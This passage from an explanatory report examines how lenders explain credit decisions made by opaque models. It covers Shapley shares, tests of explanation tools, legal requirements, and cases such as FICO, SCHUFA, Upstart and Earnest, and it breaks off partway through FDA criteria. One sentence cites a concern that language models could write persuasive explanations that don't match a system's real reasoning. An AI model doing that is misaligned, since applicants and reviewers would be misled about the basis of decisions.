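K is the number of factors, and the sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out k. f(S) is the model's output for an imaginary person with the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for all the others. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the K factors in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants.

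The calculation needs 2^K runs of the model for K factors, which is 1,024 for ten factors and about a million for 20. Nair and colleagues consider 20 manageable. A lender with hundreds of inputs has to combine them into groups or use software that approximates the shares.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 12%. The prediction is based on two flaws, high utilisation and a short credit file.

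| | Normal utilisation | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit file | 5% | 10% |
| Short credit file | 8% | 30% |

An applicant with both flaws has a risk of 30%, so the lender refuses her. Her risk is 25 percentage points above the 5% risk of a flawless reference applicant. Adding high utilisation first raises the risk by 5 points, from 5% to 10%. Adding it second raises the risk by 22 points, from 8% to 30%. Utilisation's share is the average of the two, 13.5 points. The short file adds 3 points if it comes first and 20 if second, so its share is 11.5 points.

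The two flaws add 5 and 3 points on their own. The other 17 points come from their combination, and the Shapley method assigns half of them to each flaw. This equal split is a sensible convention, but nothing in the model makes utilisation responsible for exactly half of the joint effect.

The lender could also compare her with an applicant who has a short file, or with one who has high utilisation. It would approve both applicants.

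| Reference applicant | Reference risk | Gap to explain | Share for utilisation | Share for short file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 5% | 25 points | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Short file only | 8% | 22 points | 22 | 0 |
| High utilisation only | 10% | 20 points | 0 | 20 |

Her letter could therefore list both flaws, only her high utilisation, or only her short file, and each version would accurately describe the comparison behind it. Averaging over many approved applicants makes the choice less arbitrary. If 80% of them had neither flaw, 15% had short files and 5% had high utilisation, her utilisation would account for 14.1 points and her short file for 10.2.

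None of these letters would tell her that fixing either flaw alone is enough. Paying down her cards would cut her risk to 8%, and a longer file would cut it to 10%, both below the 12% limit. A letter listing both flaws might even discourage her, since she can pay down a card next month but may have to wait years for her file to age.

A scorecard letter would also leave this out, because Regulation B doesn't require it. The lender could easily find the answer by rerunning the model with one flaw removed. So the omission comes from the law and the choice of method, and the lender could correct it without switching to a readable model.

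### References and groups in practice

Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best possible value of every input, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. They add that the most favourable reference for the applicant is the nearest point at which the lender would approve her, because it shows the smallest change she needs to make. But that point differs for every applicant and depends on an approval boundary that the lender has only estimated.

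The difference can be large. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated credit card customers and set the limit for approval at a 25% risk of default. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, so she needed to reduce it by about 4 points to be approved. The method compared her with a reference, set at the 75th percentile of each input, that had a risk of 1.6%. It therefore explained a gap of almost 28 points, most of which she didn't have to close.

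Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Swapping them one at a time can create people who could hardly exist, such as someone whose card debt exceeds her total debt, and the model's output for such people is unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore swap related inputs together. For a second refused applicant, the largest contributions when inputs were treated separately were her number of overdue accounts (31%), the amount overdue (29%) and the age of her credit history (27%), so a letter with two reasons would have described the same missed payments twice. When the researchers grouped the inputs, delinquency accounted for 76% of the gap and credit age for 30%, with small negative contributions from the other groups.

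Grouping can still leave the specific reason unclear, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out. If the group covering revolving credit has the largest share, the problem could be high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit, and the calculation doesn't show which one the notice should name. A lender that picks the wrong one sends an inaccurate notice, even if it calculated the shares correctly.

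### A test of the tools lenders can buy

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanation tools work on realistic credit models. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of this kind. Their report updates a study that FinRegLab and Stanford researchers published in April 2022.

Seven companies applied their tools to the same four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model, and a large neural network that used hundreds of items from credit reports. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a credit bureau's nationally representative sample for 2009 to 2017. For comparison, the researchers ran free tools, including SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs for inputs close to one applicant's.

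Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers could not check the explanations directly. They instead measured fidelity, meaning how reliably a tool described the model, in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the inputs the tool had named. If those inputs mattered, the model should usually refuse these applicants too. Second, they improved the named inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared that fall with the effect of improving randomly chosen inputs, and inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

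Some tools did well on both measures, for simple and complex models alike. Others did no better than picking inputs at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so a poor tool is a bigger risk for a lender using a large neural network.

The researchers also checked consistency, or whether different tools identified the same inputs for the same applicant. The accurate tools mostly agreed. They disagreed on complex models largely because those models split the same information into more inputs. A logistic regression might use one input for mortgage delinquency, while a complex model uses separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Grouping related inputs removed most of the disagreement.

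The last test was whether a refused applicant could realistically win approval within a year by changing the named inputs. Changing only a few of them was unlikely to be enough, even with the best tools, but changing broader groups of related inputs could be. The applicant in the worked example, who needed to fix only one flaw, may therefore have an easier path to approval than most.

A tool can beat random choice without finding the most important inputs. Blattner and colleagues say they could confirm only that the inputs a tool named mattered more than the alternatives tested. Their models also hadn't been through the repeated testing and revision that a lender would do before using them. Because the credit bureau had hidden some input names, the researchers couldn't test the translation into reason codes, which Sudjianto and Burakov identify as a weak point. That step can lose a lot of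 information when a lender reduces 1,000 inputs to four phrases.

Still, the study goes further than the CFPB, which told lenders to validate their explanations without specifying how. A lender could run the same checks on its own model, and would need to, because the report doesn't identify which company produced which results.

### Why explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their daily work. They called for measures to help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones, and FinRegLab's fidelity tests are an attempt to provide them.

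Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), written partly by staff of Arthur, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab test, does this by making agreement a training goal alongside accuracy. A lender's letters would then depend less on its choice of explanation tool. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, and the model may predict slightly less well, which would be a small legibility tax for post-hoc explanations.

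Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete all at once. Suppose the number of overdue accounts and the amount overdue carry nearly the same information. One model might rely more on the first, and an equally accurate model more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both models must change when the lender switches between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one model, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied, and then it isn't complete.

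As a result, a lender that retrains its model could give an unchanged applicant a different main reason for its decision. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, so scorecards with correlated characteristics have the same problem. A tie between inputs is usually acceptable in a notice, because "delinquent credit obligations" covers both.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, has more serious consequences for applicants who want to improve their scores. It covers methods, including Shapley values, whose shares add up to the total and which explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. It proves that, under these methods, an applicant can get exactly the same shares from models that behave very differently on inputs close to hers.

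For example, suppose utilisation is the only difference between an applicant, who uses 60% of her credit, and a reference applicant, who uses 20%. Two invented models predict these risks:

| Utilisation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference) | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 60% (applicant) | 15% | 15% |

Both models give utilisation a share of 10 points. If the applicant pays her balance down to 50%, her risk falls under model A and rises under model B. Someone who saw only the share would have to guess whether her risk would rise or fall.

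A lender isn't in that position, because it has the model and can run it at 50%. It can also impose a monotonic constraint, which would rule out model B. Nair and colleagues think lenders should do this for every input with a known direction. In their simulation, the constrained network was slightly more accurate on new customers than the unconstrained one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787. So the theorem matters mainly to applicants and outside reviewers who see only the explanation.

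Such readers also have to consider that a lender may prefer reasons nobody will dispute, while the applicant wants ones she can challenge. Bordt and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), argue that no single explanation of an opaque model is the true one, so whoever provides it can choose one that the applicant or an examiner can't contest. A firm can also deliberately make an explanation misleading. A regulator could limit this choice by fixing the method and the reference group in advance, but Regulation B allows lenders several options.

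### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that lenders, courts and hospitals shouldn't rely on opaque models with explanations added afterwards for high-stakes decisions. She argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model matches the opaque one in 90% of cases, for instance, one person in ten gets a false explanation. She adds that a loan officer who learns that an applicant has just sold her house can't adjust an opaque score sensibly without knowing what it already takes into account.

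These objections would matter less if opaque models were far more accurate than readable ones, but Rudin argues that they usually aren't on structured data with meaningful inputs. In the 2019 published version of her paper, she proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should use an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, a post about legal decisions, also recommends readable models for high-stakes uses of structured data. It adds that language models could make the problem worse by writing persuasive explanations that don't match the system's reasoning.

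Her claim about accuracy is only approximately true in credit, where opaque models outperform readable ones by a point or two of AUC on large US samples. A rule that required a readable model only when it did equally well would leave many large lenders free to use opaque ones.

Her point about false accounts applies directly to LIME, which replaces the opaque model with a simpler imitation, but the Shapley calculation in the worked example runs the real model on four combinations of inputs and reports exact averages. The results can still be unhelpful, because the reference may be a poor choice and the equal split of joint effects may mean little to the applicant. For a large model, the shares are usually approximations, but a lender can make them more precise with more computing time.

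The best reply to Rudin in US lending is that the law requires little of an explanation. An ECOA notice has to name the principal factors but not their size, direction or order, so an approximation can contain many small errors and still name the right factors. An error matters only if it moves a factor on or off the list, for instance by swapping the fourth and fifth largest when the notice names four.

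That reply is fairly convincing for a model with 20 well-chosen inputs, but weaker for one with 1,000, where the fourth and fifth factors may be almost tied. It also depends on the lender having validated its explanation tool, and some of the tools in the FinRegLab study would have failed validation. Finally, it covers only the applicant's letter, and explanations of individual refusals are much less help to staff who have to find a model's mistakes before it refuses anyone.

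Nair and colleagues, by contrast, object to scorecards. Because a scorecard puts people into bands, two applicants with nearly identical finances can fall on either side of a boundary and get different decisions, which is hard to justify to the one the lender refuses. Tree ensembles have the same flaw, though averaging many trees makes the jumps in the score smaller, and a smooth neural network avoids it.

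### Does a list of factors meet European law?

European law requires more than the names of factors. Which law applies to lenders isn't obvious, because the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides one for credit scoring. Under that directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. Unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, the directive also covers assessments that are only partly automated.

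The directive doesn't define "logic", which Górski notes could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a set of formulas. Before the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, courts in Amsterdam and Austria accepted the overall weights of a model's inputs as an explanation. Overall weights can mislead an applicant, because a model might give income half the weight on average even though credit history decided her case. Shapley shares calculated for her case would avoid that mistake.

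But Górski thinks that even individual shares are a "regulatory fiction", because consumers can't act on them. He wants lenders to justify their decisions as judges do. Judges set out the facts, the rules and an argument connecting them, but aren't expected to describe what happened in their brains. His evidence that people struggle with technical explanations comes largely from lawyers looking at highlighted passages of text and tax decisions, who may not resemble loan applicants reading a short list. His proposal also carries a risk, because a persuasive justification need not match what the model did. In the United States, a lender that sent one instead of the factors it had scored would break Regulation B.

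Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that current methods don't fully meet these requirements, especially on correctness and on estimating how confident a reader can be in an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by their potential to comply with the AI Act and considers, among other properties, how faithful their explanations are to the model. A faithful explanation doesn't make a discriminatory model's decision right, but it may help someone challenge the decision by correctly showing the discrimination.

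### Can an explanation reveal a wrong decision?

The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, so an explanation ought to help them do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 argument that even an accurate list of contributions isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that three common explanation methods can reveal errors in a model without showing that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a bigger loan would improve an applicant's chances. If she is right to find this absurd, the model makes mistakes about people like her. But those mistakes might affect someone who asked for $2,000 more, and her own refusal might still be correct.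 Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, so a nearby error isn't a good enough reason to overturn her decision. The same limit applies to counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar person who would have been approved, and to Anchors, which identify a few facts that are enough to determine the model's answer.

The proofs don't cover Shapley values. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a variant in a footnote and expect it to do worse, because it relies on the model's predictions for people very different from the applicant. In the worked example, the shares of 13.5 and 11.5 points explain how the model got from 5% to 30%, but the applicant can't tell from them whether 30% is right.

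The researchers propose three kinds of evidence that could show a decision was wrong. The first is a mistake in the data, such as another person's court judgment on the applicant's record. US notices already help with this, since naming a factor prompts the applicant to check it. The second is relevant information the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. The third is disagreement among equally accurate models. If a lender trained 20 such models and seven would approve her, then at least seven are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct, and she would have good grounds to ask for a second look.

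Readable models can disagree in the same way, so a lender that switched to a scorecard would still have to train several to produce this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read as already entitling people to this evidence and to what-if access, which lets them enter different values and see the result. They accept that this could be expensive and might expose trade secrets. What-if access to a scorecard would cost the lender almost nothing, because an applicant with a copy of the points table could work out the results herself.

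## Did lenders keep readable models or work around the rules?

Lenders did some of both, but the evidence that they worked around the rules is stronger. By January 2025, federal examiners had found US auto lenders scoring applicants with machine-learning models that used more than 1,000 inputs, then using a process they hadn't validated to choose the reasons given in letters explaining adverse decisions. The best-known possible example of lenders giving up accuracy to keep their models readable is the mortgage market's long use of one FICO score, but that has other explanations.

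### Paying the cost: Classic FICO

US mortgage lenders have traditionally used a version of the FICO score called Classic FICO. Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) reports that it has been in use for nearly three decades. If lenders kept an old score for that long while better methods appeared, they might have incurred a legibility tax every year.

But individual lenders had little choice. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy most conventional US mortgages and package them into securities. The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* explains that the two companies' credit-score requirements effectively become the whole industry's. For decades they required FICO scores, so a lender that could explain a neural network perfectly would still have needed FICO scores to sell them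 its loans.

Replacing the score also took a lot of preparation. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, ordered them to accept VantageScore 4.0, a rival score from the three main credit bureaus. Four months later, according to Inman, lenders were still waiting for the table of fees Fannie and Freddie would charge at each level of the new score. They also lacked historical data for FICO 10T, the newer FICO score. Without such data, a lender can't tell how often borrowers with a score of 700 have defaulted, which investors in mortgage securities would also want to know.

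Fannie Mae (2026), the Mortgage Reports article and Once (2026), in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, give these dates for the change:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders may use either VantageScore 4.0 or Classic FICO |
| December 2025 | FICO agrees to publish historical FICO 10T scores |
| May 2026 | A VantageScore 4.0 pilot begins, with about 50 lenders delivering loans |
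| September 2026 | Fannie and Freddie open VantageScore 4.0 to every approved lender |
| December 2027 (target) | Pilot lenders deliver the first FICO 10T loans |
| April 2028 (target) | Limited rollout of FICO 10T |
| September 2028 (target) | Broad use of FICO 10T |

FHFA had planned to phase out Classic FICO in the last quarter of 2025 and require lenders to use both newer scores, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement*. Under the current plan, lenders will eventually choose between the two, but Once gives no date on which Classic FICO stops being acceptable. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) presents the change as a way to lower costs through competition. Explainability doesn't seem to have been the obstacle to replacing Classic FICO.

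VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T also differ from Classic FICO in using trended data, which follows balances over time. Suppose two people each owe $4,000 on cards with a $10,000 limit, but a year ago one owed $8,000 and the other owed $1,000. A snapshot shows the same balance for both, while trended data shows that the first has been paying down debt and the second has been borrowing more. A points table could also use this data, by giving points for a falling balance. A readable model could therefore have recovered some of the accuracy that lenders lost by keeping Classic FICO. Classic FICO was also not readable to the people it affected, because FICO keeps the formula secret.

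Many lenders used VantageScore 4.0 once they could choose between credit scores. It featured in more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie and Freddie securitised between May and August 2026. In September, Fannie Mae said that 37% of conventional applications in its automated underwriting system carried a VantageScore. This doesn't prove that lenders wanted a more accurate score, since they may simply choose the one that makes the loan cheaper. Desmond Smith, an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, told Once's publication that some borrowers with a FICO score of about 642 had a VantageScore of 708, which saved them thousands of dollars in fees.

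Loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) will provide a useful comparison, because the FHA will start accepting both newer scores on 1 January 2027 under stricter rules. If a lender submits scores from more than one model, the FHA uses the lowest, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*. No FHA lender had publicly committed to the newer scores when the agency set the date in September, though it was very early to expect a commitment.

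The mortgage market supports Leike's argument that competing firms can bear a burden if all of them have to. Lenders that sold loans to Fannie and Freddie all had to use the same score, so none could win customers by switching to a better one. A rule requiring readable models might last in the same way if it covered every competitor. But the FICO requirement was backed by unusually strong enforcement, because a lender that ignored it lost its main buyers.

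### Shrinking the cost: SCHUFA and Wells Fargo

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, is a better example of a firm making its model easier to read. It lost its case over automated decisions at the EU Court of Justice in 2023, and in March 2026 it launched a new score based on 12 criteria. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, the old method used 250. That article dates the launch to 16 March, while BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* gives 17 March.

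Consumers can now in principle reproduce their own SCHUFA score, PwC Legal notes. Under the old system, SCHUFA gave consumers a "basic score" that differed from the scores it showed to businesses, according to a newspaper report that BIIA republished. SCHUFA says individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time.

The court's ruling may have encouraged the change, but it didn't require anything so simple. Even the later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment requires only an understandable explanation, which a firm could give for a model with 250 criteria. Critics had complained for years that SCHUFA's methods were opaque, so the company also had a reputation to repair.

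The new score would be less accurate than the old one if the 238 dropped criteria contained information that the other 12 didn't. Comparing the AUCs of the two scores on the same borrowers would test this directly. Customers' behaviour provides a rougher clue. SCHUFA reported that around 25% of the companies that used its industry scores had moved to the new score, but only eight of its 100 largest customers had. It expected to reach about 50% of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 by the end of 2026.

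If the new score is less accurate, that could explain why the largest customers have been slow to adopt it, since a small loss of AUC costs a big lender more. But big firms also have more systems to change, and banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching. SCHUFA's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Any loss of accuracy might also have little to do with readability. The new score replaces six industry scores, including separate ones for banks, telecommunications and mail order. If people miss phone bills for different reasons than they miss loan payments, a single score for all industries will predict both a little less accurately, however many criteria it uses. A firm could avoid that loss by publishing six readable scores.

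vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, described complaints from people whose ratings under the new score had fallen from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One told a Bavarian consumer centre that the drop was neither transparent nor justified. Replacing a formula will lower some people's scores even if nothing about them has changed, and they can add up the new points without knowing why SCHUFA chose them. The complaints don't show how many people the change affected or whether the new ratings were less accurate.

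SCHUFA sells scores and doesn't grant loans. A bank can put the new score into its own neural network along with income and account data, and the applicant could then recompute the score but not the decision. SCHUFA's example is therefore good evidence that a large firm can replace a complicated score with a readable one, but weaker evidence about how lenders decide.

In the United States, Nair and colleagues on Wells Fargo's risk staff tried to make neural networks easier to explain by combining a monotonic constraint with Shapley values. The constraint rules out some of the strangest explanations, such as a refusal caused by paying bills on time. But nobody can read the network as a points table, so the method falls somewhere between an improved readable model and an explanation added afterwards. The published test used simulated customers, so it is evidence of the bank's interest in the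 method but not of how the bank approves loans.

### Substituting explanations: what US examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) shows that at least some US auto lenders were using opaque models to refuse people credit, not only experimenting with them. Examiners reviewed machine-learning credit models, some with more than 1,000 inputs. They found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their adverse-action notices complied with the law, and had not validated that their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results.

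The CFPB directed the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings. The CFPB described better-tested explanations as the remedy and did not mention switching to a readable model.

For a large lender, this makes an opaque model fairly cheap to defend. In the earlier example, the lender with 100,000 applications gained about $1.1 million a year from its opaque model, so it could spend several hundred thousand dollars on validation and still have a net gain.

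The CFPB does not name the lenders in its findings and warns that the plural "institutions" may refer to only one. It also chose which lenders to examine, so the findings show that substitution happened but not how common it was.

The rule also didn't protect applicants as the CFPB intended. The agency had warned in 2022 that lenders needed to validate their explanations, but these lenders were using opaque models without having done so. Applicants could have received wrong reasons, and neither they nor the lenders would have known.

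Some of the models' complexity may have been unnecessary. The examiners found that the lenders kept an input if their analysis suggested it improved accuracy at all, without requiring anyone to assess by how much. If several hundred of the 1,000 inputs added almost nothing, a lender could drop them, give clearer reasons and lose very little accuracy. The CFPB didn't report testing this.

It did run a related test at credit card lenders. After finding that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants, the examiners used free software to search for alternatives to the lenders' models. For most of the models, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the differences meaningfully while predicting about as well. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect in models that lenders were using. The examiners kept the same machine-learning algorithm throughout and didn't look for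 a readable model, so the test doesn't show whether one would have been equally accurate.

### Upstart's no-action letters

Upstart runs an online platform that matches borrowers with lenders and supplies an AI underwriting model. In 2017 it obtained a no-action letter from the CFPB, meaning the agency's staff did not then intend to recommend supervisory or enforcement action against the company under ECOA. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its applications, its decisions and its model's effect on access to credit. The letter covered the model as described in Upstart's application, and the CFPB stressed it wasn't endorsing any variable or modelling technique.

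In results that Upstart supplied and the CFPB later published, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average annual interest cost of its approved loans was 16% lower. For example, if the traditional model approved 1,000 people at an average rate of 20%, Upstart's would approve 1,270 at an average of 16.8%.

This is far more than other evidence suggests a change in model type alone would produce. In FinRegLab's simulation, XGBoost approved about 4% more people than logistic regression on the same data. Upstart's figures combine the effects of machine learning and alternative data, which is information lenders don't traditionally use in credit scoring. Its applicants and baseline model also differed from FinRegLab's, and the CFPB didn't replicate the company's analysis. The figures are decent evidence that Upstart had a commercial reason to avoid a traditional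 scorecard, but they are a poor estimate of the legibility tax.

The 2017 letter ran for three years. The CFPB issued Upstart a second one in November 2020 and ended it in June 2022 at the company's request. Upstart cited changing priorities at the agency and the need to keep its risk models accurate, according to *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022). The first letter had protected a particular model, and a similar limit in the second would have been awkward for a firm that wants to keep retraining. If that was the problem, a rule that allows any kind of model can still reduce accuracy by making models hard to update.

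Upstart's arrangement also helps explain how smaller lenders could afford opaque models. In its application for the second letter, Upstart (2020) describes a shared platform on which partners set their own eligibility rules, loan terms and target loss rates. Each partner avoids the cost of building a model but has to trust Upstart's.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

The reasons lenders give for credit decisions can be wrong even when part of the system is readable. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law.

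According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest employees who refused an application picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the rank of the applicant's school or the average default rate of its former students. When the true reason was missing, the employee chose another one. Earnest also used software to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one, and an employee then had to work out the reason for the model's refusal without being able to see it.

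If an applicant lost most of her points because many people from her college had defaulted, her letter might have cited a different listed reason, such as her income, and she could have spent a year trying to fix the wrong thing.

Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose, so its trouble didn't come simply from an opaque model. An analyst could have found the correct reason for a refusal by subtraction, but the employee would still have needed a menu that included it. A readable model makes accurate reasons easy to find, but the lender's letter-writing software also has to include them.

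The settlement requires Earnest to test its models annually for unequal effects, keep an inventory of their algorithms, data and parameters, and adopt a model risk management policy that covers Regulation B. Federal supervisors expected similar duties of banks, which suggests that a state can impose them on a lender outside the banking system. One settlement is little evidence of how often states will do so, and other lenders could follow the same practices as Earnest without being noticed.

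### Explanation methods in the UK

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, regularly survey financial firms about AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms. Among those using AI, 81% used an explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. Gradient boosting, the family of tree ensembles that includes XGBoost, accounted for 32% of all reported AI uses.

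So opaque models with explanations added afterwards are common in British finance. But the figures cover every use of AI, from insurance to internal IT, and a firm that applies Shapley values to one fraud model counts the same as a firm that applies them to every loan refusal. The figures probably also miss many traditional scorecards, since a bank may not think of a points table as AI.

A lender that runs Shapley software isn't necessarily trying to avoid a readability rule. Developers also use feature importance to find mistakes and check whether a model's behaviour makes sense. British firms use these methods too, though the American notice rule doesn't apply to their UK customers.

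A firm can use an explanation method without understanding its models. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the technology, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms attributed the partial understanding largely to knowing less about models from outside suppliers.

Outside suppliers have since become more important. In the regulators' fourth survey, published in October 2026, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). For these systems, a lender may depend on the supplier for the explanation as well as the prediction. Of the survey's 196 respondents, 86% used AI, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions against comparing this directly with the 75% in 2024 because the respondents and the scope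 of the questions changed.

Although the use of generative AI has grown, few lenders yet let it make loan decisions. Generative systems made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, but fewer than 10% of respondents were using or planning to use AI agents for high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments.

### Relocating opaque models

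Fraud detection is a likely place to find opaque models just outside the rules. A third of the UK firms in the 2024 survey used AI for it, and another 31% expected to within three years. The EU's AI Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit assessment.

But firms would have good reasons to use opaque models against fraud even without explainability rules. Fraudsters change their methods quickly, there are millions of transactions to learn from, and disclosing why a transaction was blocked would help the next fraudster. Fraud models also give US lenders only a limited way around the rules, because a lender that refuses an application based on one still owes the applicant a notice. Only uses such as monitoring payments on an existing card are clearly exempt from this duty, and even then a decision to close the account can trigger it.

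The rule has a wider gap for pricing. Under Regulation B, if a lender offers an applicant a worse rate than she requested and she accepts the loan, that isn't an adverse action. She therefore has no right under ECOA to the lender's reasons, though she may get a separate notice under credit-reporting law. A lender could approve people with a scorecard and use a neural network to decide what to charge them.

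The American cases don't show lenders dividing the work that way. The CFPB reviewed the card lenders' models in both underwriting and pricing, Upstart's 2017 no-action letter covered both, and Earnest used its scores to recommend both approval and an interest rate. These firms used complex models, or in Earnest's case a flawed scorecard, for decisions the rule covered. The cases can't rule out that other lenders moved their opaque models to decisions outside the rule, because a regulator investigating refusals is unlikely to notice such a move.

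For marketing and debt collection, the older evidence points towards habit, since lenders used scorecards there too, although they didn't owe anyone a reason.

### Weakening the rules

US agencies relaxed several of the relevant rules in 2025 and 2026, partly because of industry complaints. Orrick describes complaints about rigid model risk guidance, but these aren't the same as requests to use opaque models. A community bank that resented validating its scorecard every year would have made the same complaint.

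The auto lenders were already using models with more than 1,000 inputs before January 2025, so the CFPB's withdrawal of its circulars that May cannot explain their behaviour. Upstart had been using machine learning for years by then. The rules in force at the time evidently did not stop some lenders from adopting opaque models, so relaxing them may change less than supporters or opponents expect.

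None of this evidence separates the effect of the rules on lenders' choice of model from the effects of lenders' size, data, software and investors. The 2026 change to the bank guidance may allow a cleaner test. It gave the most freedom to banks with $1 billion to $30 billion in assets. If these banks now adopt opaque models faster than finance companies of similar size, which never had to follow the guidance, the guidance was probably holding the banks back.

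The notice rule would be harder to test in a similar way, because it covers every US lender and so leaves no unregulated group for comparison. Researchers would have to compare decisions within one lender, such as whom it sends card offers to and whom it approves, and would need that lender's internal test results.

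## What did medical regulators ask for, and what did developers build?

US medical-device law doesn't require software to use a readable model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a device is safe and whether it works, and a developer can show both whether the software uses a neural network or a points table. Since 2016, developers have been able to keep some software out of device regulation, partly by letting clinicians check the basis of its recommendations. These developers can choose between showing the software's reasoning and going through review, whereas a US lender has to find reasons for every refusal.

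### Premarket review

Software generally counts as a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Unless the risk is low, the developer usually has to take one of three routes before selling it:

| Route | Which devices | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
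| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General safeguards, or ones specific to that kind of device, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Those with the highest risk | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective |

Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. It could run the software on old scans with known diagnoses and report how many nodules it found and how many false alarms it raised. The FDA would expect a description of the algorithm and its training data, but no one would need to be able to work out by hand why the software marked a particular spot. A more accurate opaque model would produce better test results, so review itself imposes no legibility tax.

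### The Cures Act exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about patients, from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the Act. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
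2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The criteria are law, while the FDA's interpretation of them is only guidance, which developers don't have to follow.

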